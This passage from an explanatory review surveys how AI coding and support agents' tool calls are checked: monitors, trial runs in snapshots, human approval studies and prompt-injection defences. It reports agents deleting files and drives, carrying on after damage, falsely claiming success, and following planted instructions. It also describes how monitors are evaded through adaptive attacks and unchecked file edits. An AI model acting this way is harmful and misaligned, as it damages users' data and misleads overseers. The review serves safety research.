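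In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a more demanding version, in which the agent audits its reasons before acting on them. Their system, SAVER, has the model write several lines of reasoning in different styles and picks a varied selection. It then looks for steps the evidence doesn't support, such as hidden assumptions and circular arguments. It rewrites only those steps and repeats the audit until it finds no more.

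The paper calls a step "unfaithful" if it lacks support, whether or not it was the model's real reason. For reasoning *τ* with *L* steps, the unfaithfulness rate is

U(τ) = (1/L) Σ<sub>l</sub> 1[Γ(s<sub>l</sub>) < ε],

where *Γ(s<sub>l</sub>)* scores how well the task, the earlier steps and the available evidence support step *s<sub>l</sub>*, and *ε* is the lowest acceptable score. In words, it's the share of steps without enough support. If the lamp agent reasoned in four steps and one of them was "the worker wants a refund", based only on "Sort out order 7316", the rate would be 25%.

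Here is the accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA) and on claims to verify (FEVER).

| How the model answered | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 34.8% | 53.7% |
| After writing out its reasoning | 38.3% | 55.9% |
| After criticising and revising a draft | 40.8% | 57.6% |
| After a debate between several copies | 43.1% | 60.7% |
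| With SAVER | 43.7% | 61.1% |

Checking the reasoning helped more than writing it out, which helped only a little. But SAVER barely beat the debate, so the gain may come from considering several answers rather than from the particular auditing method. These tasks also have correct answers that the model can work out from evidence. With a request like "Sort out order 7316", an audit might at best show the agent that it needs to ask for clarification.

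A shop that wants its agent to think first can still follow Anthropic and hide the agent's reasoning from the monitor. The agent would write its reason before the call, and the shop's program would delete the `justification` field before sending the call to the monitor. The shop could log the text for a person to read if a refund later turned out to be wrong.

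## Is the text of a call enough, or must its effects be seen?

Even an honest explanation covers only what the agent knows about its call. Suppose a programmer has changed the shop's refund tool so that it also cancels any items in the order that haven't shipped. The worker asks for the $40 kettle refund, the agent makes exactly that call, and the customer loses a toaster they were still waiting for. The call is valid and the agent's intent is sound, but the worker would have wanted to stop it.

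Coding agents are especially exposed to this problem because a shell command can run code that isn't in the call. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove a project's build files and recompile the program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. A file in the project, called the Makefile, determines what `clean` deletes. In one project it deletes only build files, which the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. A monitor that reads only the request and the command gets the same input for both projects.

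A call can also look worse than it is. *Lumen-bench* (2026) describes a call that looks harmful but does nothing, because it filters job candidates by a field that no candidate's record contains.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction to the damage was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People mostly report failures, so these reports don't show how often agents cause damage. But the agents' reactions suggest that reading their reasoning often wouldn't have helped.

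### Caper: run the command, then decide

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper, which runs each shell command before deciding whether to accept it.

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the agent's project.
2. It runs the command there with the network disabled. It records which files the command reads and changes, which connections it attempts and what it prints, but holds the output back from the agent.
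3. Ordinary code condenses the record into a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, printed output and reads of passwords or keys. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines. The median report is 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record.
4. A monitor model receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, and judges whether the effects are within what the user asked for.
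5. If the monitor allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, a command that also deletes three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, so the monitor blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the original command, which deleted the tables.

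Restoring a snapshot can undo damage that would otherwise be permanent. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that Google's coding agent misinterpreted a command to clear a cache and erased a user's whole D: drive. OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) describes the loss as irreversible.

### How Caper performed

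Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. The first, from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), has 716 tasks in software projects where the agent can easily do harm. Some projects contain planted instructions. Others let the agent choose a reckless method, or contain a warning that a seemingly ordinary request is dangerous. The score depends on the agent's commands and their effects, not just its final answer.

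Hu and colleagues ran 13 models on these tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, caused harm in 54.7% of runs, excluding runs in which it failed to make progress or refused unnecessarily. Across all models, 47.7% of harmful runs came from misunderstanding the task and 25.4% from following planted instructions.

The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, extends a set of tasks by Zhong and colleagues. The user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. The harmful code is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each of these 102 tasks also has a harmless version.

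Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on the 682 SABER tasks that need only a shell. The SABER rates cover the tasks that received a final verdict for every system.

| | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Four other systems | 15.0–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
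| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison with auto mode is Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same software, agent and monitor model. But that monitor was GPT-5.6 Luna, not the model Anthropic uses, so the results don't show how well auto mode works for customers.

YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues designed, shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the changes. In their own test, Claude Code undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job, for example when a deployment script deleted the source folder. Wu and colleagues conclude that someone other than the agent should judge the effects before they become final. But their test left out the user's final review, a central part of YoloFS, where the user could still have rejected the damage behind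 the 35.3%.

Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins, but on SABER it blocked 23.7% of all commands, and the share of tasks completed without harm fell from 57.4% with no check to 48.6% with Caper. SABER has no harmless twins, so it's unclear how many of those blocks were mistakes.

Wu and colleagues also revised SABER's scoring after finding errors in it. For example, the original rules counted checking a script's syntax as running it. Under those rules, Caper's harm rate is 9.0% instead of 6.7%, still well below auto mode's 16.0%.

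### Why the twins matter

A dangerous task and its twin have the same request, command and files, except for the tool's code. If a check never learns what that code does, then

P(block | dangerous) = P(block | harmless).

Making such a check stricter raises both numbers, so a system can't get a good score by blocking everything that looks suspicious, as it could on a benchmark of only dangerous tasks.

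Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of dangerous tasks and the matching command in 3.9% of twins. Without the effects report, Caper's monitor was much stricter, but it blocked 61.8% of the twins. With the report, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and only one of the 102 twins.

The twins are a weaker test of whether a monitor understands what the user wants. When the monitor received only the command and the effects report, without the request or the conversation, harm fell to 1.0% and it blocked no twins, probably because replacing a source file with the comment "// removed" looks wrong whatever the user asked for. A deletion that one user had requested and another hadn't would be harder to judge.

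### Predicting the effects instead

A monitor could avoid the trial run by having a model predict what a command will do. When Wu and colleagues tried this, harm on YoloFS-Ext was 3.9%, about as low as with observed effects, but the monitor blocked 61.8% of the twins. It blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read. A trial run adds only about half a second to each allowed command.

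Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found that predictions of a call's effects became less reliable for later steps. On office-style tasks with one open model, a required check of predicted effects raised a safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. To test whether the content of the predictions mattered, they replaced it with irrelevant text. The score rose further, to 88.6, while task completion fell by about ten points. Some of the safety gain may therefore have come from hindering the agent's work.

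Giving the agent real results from a sandbox didn't solve the problem either. The safety score was 84.7, and agents still broke rules later in the task. Caper's results on YoloFS-Ext were more favourable to trial runs, but YoloFS-Ext mostly tests whether a monitor can spot one damaging command, while Zhao and colleagues scored how well the agent kept to the rules over a whole task.

### What a trial run can miss

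Restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email or a payment. Caper disables the network for this reason, so a trial run of `issue_refund` would show an attempted connection to the payment company and then probably fail. Wu and colleagues suggest sending such requests to a stand-in service that records them and returns placeholder answers. The trial would then reveal the toaster's cancellation only if the shop's own code cancelled it. If the payment company's software did, the trial would show nothing unusual.

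*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays outside effects by keeping messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. The delay also lets it catch steps that are harmful only in combination, such as summarising logs that contain a secret key and sending the summary to colleagues. It stopped violations in all 45 risky workflows that Chen and colleagues tested, while their simplified versions of existing defences did so in 14. Delaying a refund until the agent has finished with the ticket would be easy, but a request to an outside service can't be delayed until the end if the agent needs the reply for its next step.

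Harm can also come after the trial. A program might wait until next week to act, or detect the sandbox and do no harm inside it. An attacker could spread the damage across several harmless-looking commands or plant text in a file to mislead the monitor that reads the report. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper. Each system ran each task only once, and every test of an approval system used the same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash. With 102 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Caper's 7.8% runs from 4.0% to 14.7%.

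Caper checks only shell commands. If the agent overwrites a settings file with its editing tool, Caper leaves that decision to the surrounding software.

### Calls that change on the way

Sometimes the command that runs isn't the one the model wrote. A command passes through several pieces of software before it runs, and each may interpret quotation marks or backslashes differently. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, give the example of `console.log("test")`, which prints the word "test". It can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which looks for a variable named `test`.

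The team examined 47,828 shell calls from six developers' work on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Of all the shell calls in the sample, including simple ones, about 2.5% changed. When the software altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error 80.7% of the time.

In a separate test, 13 models had to save a change to a project, along with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the saved message matched the intended one in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent claimed success anyway.

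Altered commands are mainly a Windows problem. On Linux, all 161,214 calls in one set of Codex sessions arrived unchanged. Commands changed only where the agent's software processed them before the shell read them.

Software between the model and the shell can alter a command, so a monitor that reads the model's call may approve something other than what runs. A trial run would show the altered command's effects if the command passed through the same software. Yang and colleagues instead try to prevent the change, for example by putting the command in a file that the shell reads directly. Their system, INTACT, refuses to run a command it can't deliver unchanged. In replays of 173 failed tasks with altered calls, repairing the delivery made 137 succeed.

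Altered calls also make it harder to assign blame. In a sample of 102 failures, human reviewers traced 56 to the software that delivered the call, while a model that read the agents' records attributed 97 to the agent. Some apparent cases of bad judgement in such records may be delivery errors.

Yang and colleagues use "intent" to mean what the model's call means, not what the user wants. By their definition, if a planted instruction caused a refund, the refund would still count as executed as intended as long as the right amount reached the right customer.

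### The lamp's effects are always the same

In all three histories of the lamp refund, the shop pays out $64.50 and marks the order as refunded. Observing the effects therefore distinguishes the two `make clean` projects but not the three refunds.

If the worker wrote "Summarise the ticket", that message is enough to rule out a refund, with or without a trial run. If the worker wrote "Sort out order 7316", Caper's report would show a correct refund to the right customer, which fits one reasonable reading of the request. The shop could show the worker that report before the money went out. The worker was expecting a new lamp, so the word "refund" might alert them to the mistake.

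## Do people catch unsound calls?

Many of the checks described so far, from Progent to Claude Code's auto mode, fall back on asking a person. This makes sense because the person knows what they meant by a request like "Sort out order 7316". User approval is also used to evaluate other checks. For example, OpenAI tested its reviewer on requests that users had approved. But a person who knows what they meant can still approve a call without reading it.

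### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 professional testers it had hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

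The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they blocked.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check. They caught 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so they tended to miss the same commands it did. Blocking a command whenever either objected would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

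Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected ordinary prompts. If they wrongly rejected 3% of acceptable calls, about the rate at which Claude Code's users reject prompts of any kind, the ratio in the odds formula would be 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89. Then if 1 in 1,000 proposed calls were unsound, about 1 in 1,100 approved calls would be. With auto mode's miss rate in this study and the 0.4% false-block rate from its March tests, about 1 in 9,000 approved calls would be unsound.

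The testers also got worse as they went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is *approval fatigue*, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop looking closely at the next one. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized how many prompts came before each dangerous command. If people who clicked quickly got through more prompts, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

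The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. A developer with a live database would probably take more care. But these commands looked dangerous, unlike many unsound calls. A distracted worker has less reason to pause over a $64.50 refund than over a command that wipes a disk.

Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it could be much smaller in real work. The experiment didn't test people who study a few high-stakes changes closely, so Anthropic's advice to review such changes personally may still be good for them.

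### What approval rates can show

In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The August figure was 97%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because if 1 in 1,000 prompts were unsound, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, about thirteen times the rate for single actions. They would reject far fewer if they were approving out of habit, so they are probably reading the plans, at least in part. Plans come up less often than commands, arrive while the user is still thinking about what they want, and give the user more to object to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) points out that denying one action is different from ruling out a whole approach, and that permission systems should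 let users do either. A developer who dislikes an agent's approach may have no useful way to express that in a prompt about a single command.

But Anthropic's figure doesn't separate rejections of sound plans from rejections of unsound ones, so it doesn't show how often users catch an unsound plan. The worker might reject a sound plan for the kettle refund because it leaves out an apology to the customer. Users also change their minds, or ask for a second draft because asking takes no effort. If they rejected 39% of the sound plans and 39% of the unsound ones, their approval would be no evidence of soundness.

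### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

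Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

This comparison is closer to real work than the study with testers. But nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have differed in skill, in the risks they took or in the systems they worked on.

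The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the share would be 6.3%. If something in the auto mode records made them flag about 2,600 sessions, the share would be 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions were flagged in each mode. A model graded the sessions, so any mistakes it made about what users had asked for would affect the percentages.

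### Do people notice a flawed plan?

Controlled studies can answer a question the 39% leaves open, because the researchers know which plans are bad. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. The agent wrote a plan for each task, and three of the six plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent as it carried them out, some could do both and some neither.

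Participants then said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. They trusted the good plans 75–97% of the time but distrusted the flawed ones only 3–27% of the time. On average they were right about 50% of the time, the same as if they had trusted all six plans.

In the clearest case, a currency exchange, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step and the agent could perform only one action per step. Without edits, this plan failed every time, yet 80–89% of the participants who couldn't edit it trusted it. The credit card plan is weaker evidence that people miss flaws, because the agent still got the right result 78% of the time when left alone, so people had some reason to trust it.

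Letting participants edit plans raised the currency plan's success rate from zero to 10–13%, but made all three good plans worse on average. Letting them correct the agent during the work was more useful. For a trip to Japan, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request, and participants who could step in raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. He and colleagues conclude that involvement in carrying out a plan helps more consistently than involvement in writing it.

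The researchers' agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now outdated, and participants read plans for tasks the researchers had chosen. A worker reading a plan for their own request might notice more. The result is still evidence against assuming that an approved plan is sound.

Making people think harder about a plan has had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. They planted an error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) in three of the plans. Some participants had to identify what the AI had assumed, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

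Participants judged the flawed plans less accurately than the good ones. Those who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than those who answered the "what if" question, but they weren't clearly better than the control group. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranked the assumptions group last in accuracy. It also reversed the effect of the planted errors, so the two analyses may have coded accuracy in opposite directions. Until this discrepancy is explained, the experiment doesn't show that asking either question works better than asking none.

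A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In one case, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

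The team then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. With 12 people, a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a plan to refund the lamp would seem reasonable too.

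### Everyday actions in plain language

People do much better than 13.6% in some settings. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them. Each prompt described the action in ordinary words.

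Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. At those rates, approval would reduce the share of unsound calls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,300. A refund is closer to these actions than to a shell command, so a support worker might do about as well. But more than a third of the study's actions were overreach, which could have kept participants alert, and 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

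The results varied a lot by action. Only 21% of these participants let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Like the phone call, the $15 shipping refund looks helpful, and it is cheap, so many workers would probably approve it.

In a second group, a model handled eight of the necessary actions and left the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven that went too far. This is close to an ideal filter, yet participants approved 46.1% of the actions that went too far. Handing the hardest cases to a person therefore doesn't guarantee that the person will stop the bad ones.

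A third group set standing rules in advance for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" 81% of the time. This group blocked the least overreach, about 40%. When asked during the day, they approved 24 of 56 actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but approval that reverses people's stated wishes that often is hard to treat as a reliable record of what they want.

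All three groups reported feeling in control. Nothing in the simulation was real. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, though the results were similar without them.

### Why people approve

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions carefully before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Differences in how much they used agents didn't explain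 this gap.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People may overstate how careful they are, so the true figures could be worse.

Sometimes reading carefully wouldn't help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information a person needs in order to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

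People also depend on visible signs of trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure, but often missed those that passed the available tests and remained confident in the work. The study covered finished code rather than approval prompts, but an unsound refund also gives no visible sign of trouble.

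People might notice more if they are asked less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending that person more actions can make the system less safe. For a rough illustration using rates from Anthropic's testers, suppose a worker who reviews every refund catches 5% of the unsound ones, while a worker who reviews only a selected few catches 17% of the unsound ones in that selection. The second worker catches more overall if the selection includes at least 30% of all unsound refunds, because 0.05/0.17 is about 0.29.

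What the agent asks may also matter. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues stepped in more often because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%), and 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. If a worker types "Sort out order 7316", the agent could ask "Refund or replacement?" before it proposes anything. The worker can't answer that by clicking "approve". None of these studies tested whether such questions catch more mistakes than approval prompts do.

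## Do the results hold for unclear requests and new attacks?

Most miss rates that companies publish for monitor models come from actions already recognised as dangerous, or from attacks written before the test began. Real use can be harder, because workers type unclear requests like "Sort out order 7316", and an attacker whose planted instruction fails can write another.

### Similar targets

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on requests with a clear goal but unclear limits. The 128 prompts asked Claude to cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services, or delete old branches or stored files. One prompt asked it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in the development queue. That request covers job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s, which has the same ticket number.

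Some prompts named their target, while others said only that something "could use attention". They also varied in how many things they covered and how much damage a mistake could do. A fixed rule based on the ticket, the owner and the queue determined what each prompt authorised.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 changes in isolated test environments, and Claude Opus judged each one against the rule. A person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44.

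| Task | Unauthorised actions that auto mode allowed | Authorised actions that it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Deleting stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Deleting branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| **All** | **115 of 142** | **22 of 111** |

The miss rate was 81.0%, up from 17% in Anthropic's March tests, and the false-block rate was 19.8%, up from 0.4%. With the new rates, the ratio in the odds formula is 0.810/0.802, or about 1.01. An action that auto mode allowed was therefore about as likely to be unauthorised as any other action in the test, so passing auto mode was no more informative in this test than passing a schema check in strict mode.

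That ratio partly reflects the mix of tasks, because most of the unauthorised actions involved stored files and many of the authorised ones were restarts. For job cancellations alone, the ratio is about 0.59, so auto mode's approval was somewhat informative there. The agent also retried blocked restarts one at a time, which raised the number of false blocks.

### Why 81% instead of 17%

Part of the difference comes from edits to files inside the project folder, which the monitor never judges. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and all 51 unauthorised ones went through.

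The agent made these edits when it couldn't find the command it expected. If the command for cancelling a job was missing, for example, it edited the file that listed the jobs instead. In the test, changing the file counted as changing the system. On many real systems, editing a local list of jobs wouldn't cancel anything, but some projects contain files that control live services. If the shop recorded refunds in such a file, an agent whose refund tool was down could add the $15 shipping refund there, and the edit would never reach the monitor.

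This gap still existed in October. In the version of Claude Code that Wu and colleagues compared with Caper, the monitor did not check permitted edits inside the working folder.

But the file edits explain only about 11 points of the 64-percentage-point gap between the two miss rates. Of the 91 unauthorised actions that the monitor judged, it allowed 64, or 70.3%.

The two tests also counted different things. In each of Anthropic's 52 cases, a person had noticed that something was wrong. Ji and colleagues counted any action on an unauthorised target, even a single job in a development queue. Nearly half of the unauthorised actions they counted were in low-risk settings like this, and auto mode missed 88.1% of those. In high-risk settings, it missed 74.7% of unauthorised actions and blocked 34.8% of authorised ones.

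The monitor often lacked the information it needed, too. Without the tools' results, it has no list showing who owns job-dev-4812-s.

Ji and colleagues say their figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Their results show how much a miss rate can depend on the cases tested, but they don't show that Anthropic measured its own cases wrongly.

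Vague wording seems to have mattered less than the similar targets. Auto mode missed 80.8% of unauthorised actions after the most explicit prompts and 87.8% after the vaguest, but only 72.7% at one level in between. Its miss rate was highest, at 94.4%, when the prompt named a single target, compared with 77.6% when it covered a wide range. Ji and colleagues suspect that the monitor treats deleting many things as risky and deleting one thing as routine. The printed confidence intervals for those two rates overlap (83.3–100% and 65.6–88.9%), although the paper says they don't.

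All the prompts in this test made the type of action fairly clear, so the test doesn't show how auto mode handles a request like "Sort out order 7316", which leaves open whether the worker wants a refund.

Ji and colleagues also ran the tasks with all permission checks turned off. Claude completed 29.7% of them safely without checks and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of four tasks out of 128. Each prompt ran once in each mode, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic has since replaced the monitor model and tightened its standard for consent, which may have improved the results for actions the monitor reviews.

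### No successes in 720 attempts

Auto mode did much better in a test of prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in July 2026. The company ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

| Agent | Permission checks | Successful attacks |
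|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models | None | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |

The zero success rate is little evidence of how well auto mode's monitor works, because Claude already resisted nearly every attack without the monitor. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts.

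Auto-review had far more attacks to stop, and it reduced the number that succeeded by about 69%. That is well below the 99.3% of synthetic injections it refused in OpenAI's own test. But Trajectory Labs delivered its attacks through browser tools it had built, and if those tools weren't marked as needing approval, some attacks may never have reached the reviewer. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

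Zero successes doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose an attack would work in a share *p* of all scenarios like these, and would work every time in those scenarios. The chance of seeing no success in 72 scenarios is then

(1 − p)<sup>72</sup>.

If attacks work in a fraction *p* of scenarios, the chance that none succeeds in 72 scenarios is (1 − *p*)<sup>72</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/72</sup>, or about 4.1%. So the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with attacks that work in up to about 4% of scenarios. The same calculation would give a limit of about 0.4% if all 720 runs had been independent. They weren't, because the ten runs of each scenario use the same attack on the same task, and an attack that fails once will probably fail again.

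The repeats help find attacks that work only some of the time. An attack that works in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, but the chance is only 40% for one that works in 5% of attempts, so the test could easily have missed an attack like that.

Even the 4% limit applies only to attacks similar to those in the test. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models it tested. A real attacker could instead keep revising an attack against the model the shop uses.

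Willison would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. Determined adversaries have misled deployed reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this for Auto-review, and *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an outside researcher succeeded against Claude Code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic calls this working as designed.

### Does it look like an attack, or does it follow from the task?

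In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why many defences do well on a fixed set of attacks but fail on new ones. They argue that these defences check whether the text an agent reads looks or behaves like an attack, when they should check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task.

In symbols, such a defence bases its decision *δ* on features *φ* of the text *o* that a tool returned:

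δ(o) = f(φ(o)).

The features might be suspicious phrases, or signs that the text has changed the agent's behaviour. An attacker controls *o*, so they can keep the same goal and search for a wording that the defence accepts. But they can't change the user's request. If the worker typed "Summarise the ticket", a refund doesn't follow from it, however the planted line is worded.

To test this, He and colleagues used both fixed attacks and adaptive ones, which revise the planted text after seeing how the agent responds. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

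| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 3.3% | 33.8% | 65.4% |
| MELON, which compares the agent with a hidden second run | 3.9% | 20.8% | 59.6% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 3.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| RETA, the paper's own defence | 2.9% | 2.9% | 55.8% |

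PIGuard stopped about nine tenths of the fixed attacks but gave no protection on average against adaptive ones. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, and the adaptive ones on 40 that the team chose because the undefended model was vulnerable to them, so comparing defences against the same type of attack is fairer than comparing results between the two types.

RETA trains the agent itself in two stages:

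1. A model that plays the attacker writes planted instructions. It earns a reward when one works and a further reward for using a strategy unlike its earlier ones.
2. The agent trains on the successful attacks. It earns rewards for not carrying out the attacker's task, for completing the user's, and for reasoning that does two things before each call: it identifies any text that tries to redirect the agent, and it shows that the call follows from the user's task alone.

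The reward for new strategies matters because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat one strategy. In a pilot, training on such repetitive attacks raised the success rate of one unfamiliar type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

On a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B, RETA reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 14.2% to 3.75%. The most effective adaptive attack succeeded in 7.5% of cases on Qwen and 5% on Llama. The Qwen figure is 3 out of 40, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 20%.

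These results support training on varied attacks more clearly than they support the general argument. When the team trained Qwen only on fixed attacks, one type of adaptive attack succeeded 50% of the time. Training on varied attacks instead reduced this to 17.5%, and adding the reasoning and the combined rewards reduced it to 7.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the agent learned to check its calls against the task. In a separate comparison, though, adding such reasoning to ordinary training reduced the same attack's success rate from 40% to 27.5%.

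RETA still failed in ways described in earlier sections. Sometimes the agent wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then followed it anyway, and sometimes it refused to use information that the task required. Such a refusal could affect the kettle refund, since the $40 price comes from the order database. RETA also completed fewer tasks under adaptive attack than MetaSecAlign did on Qwen.

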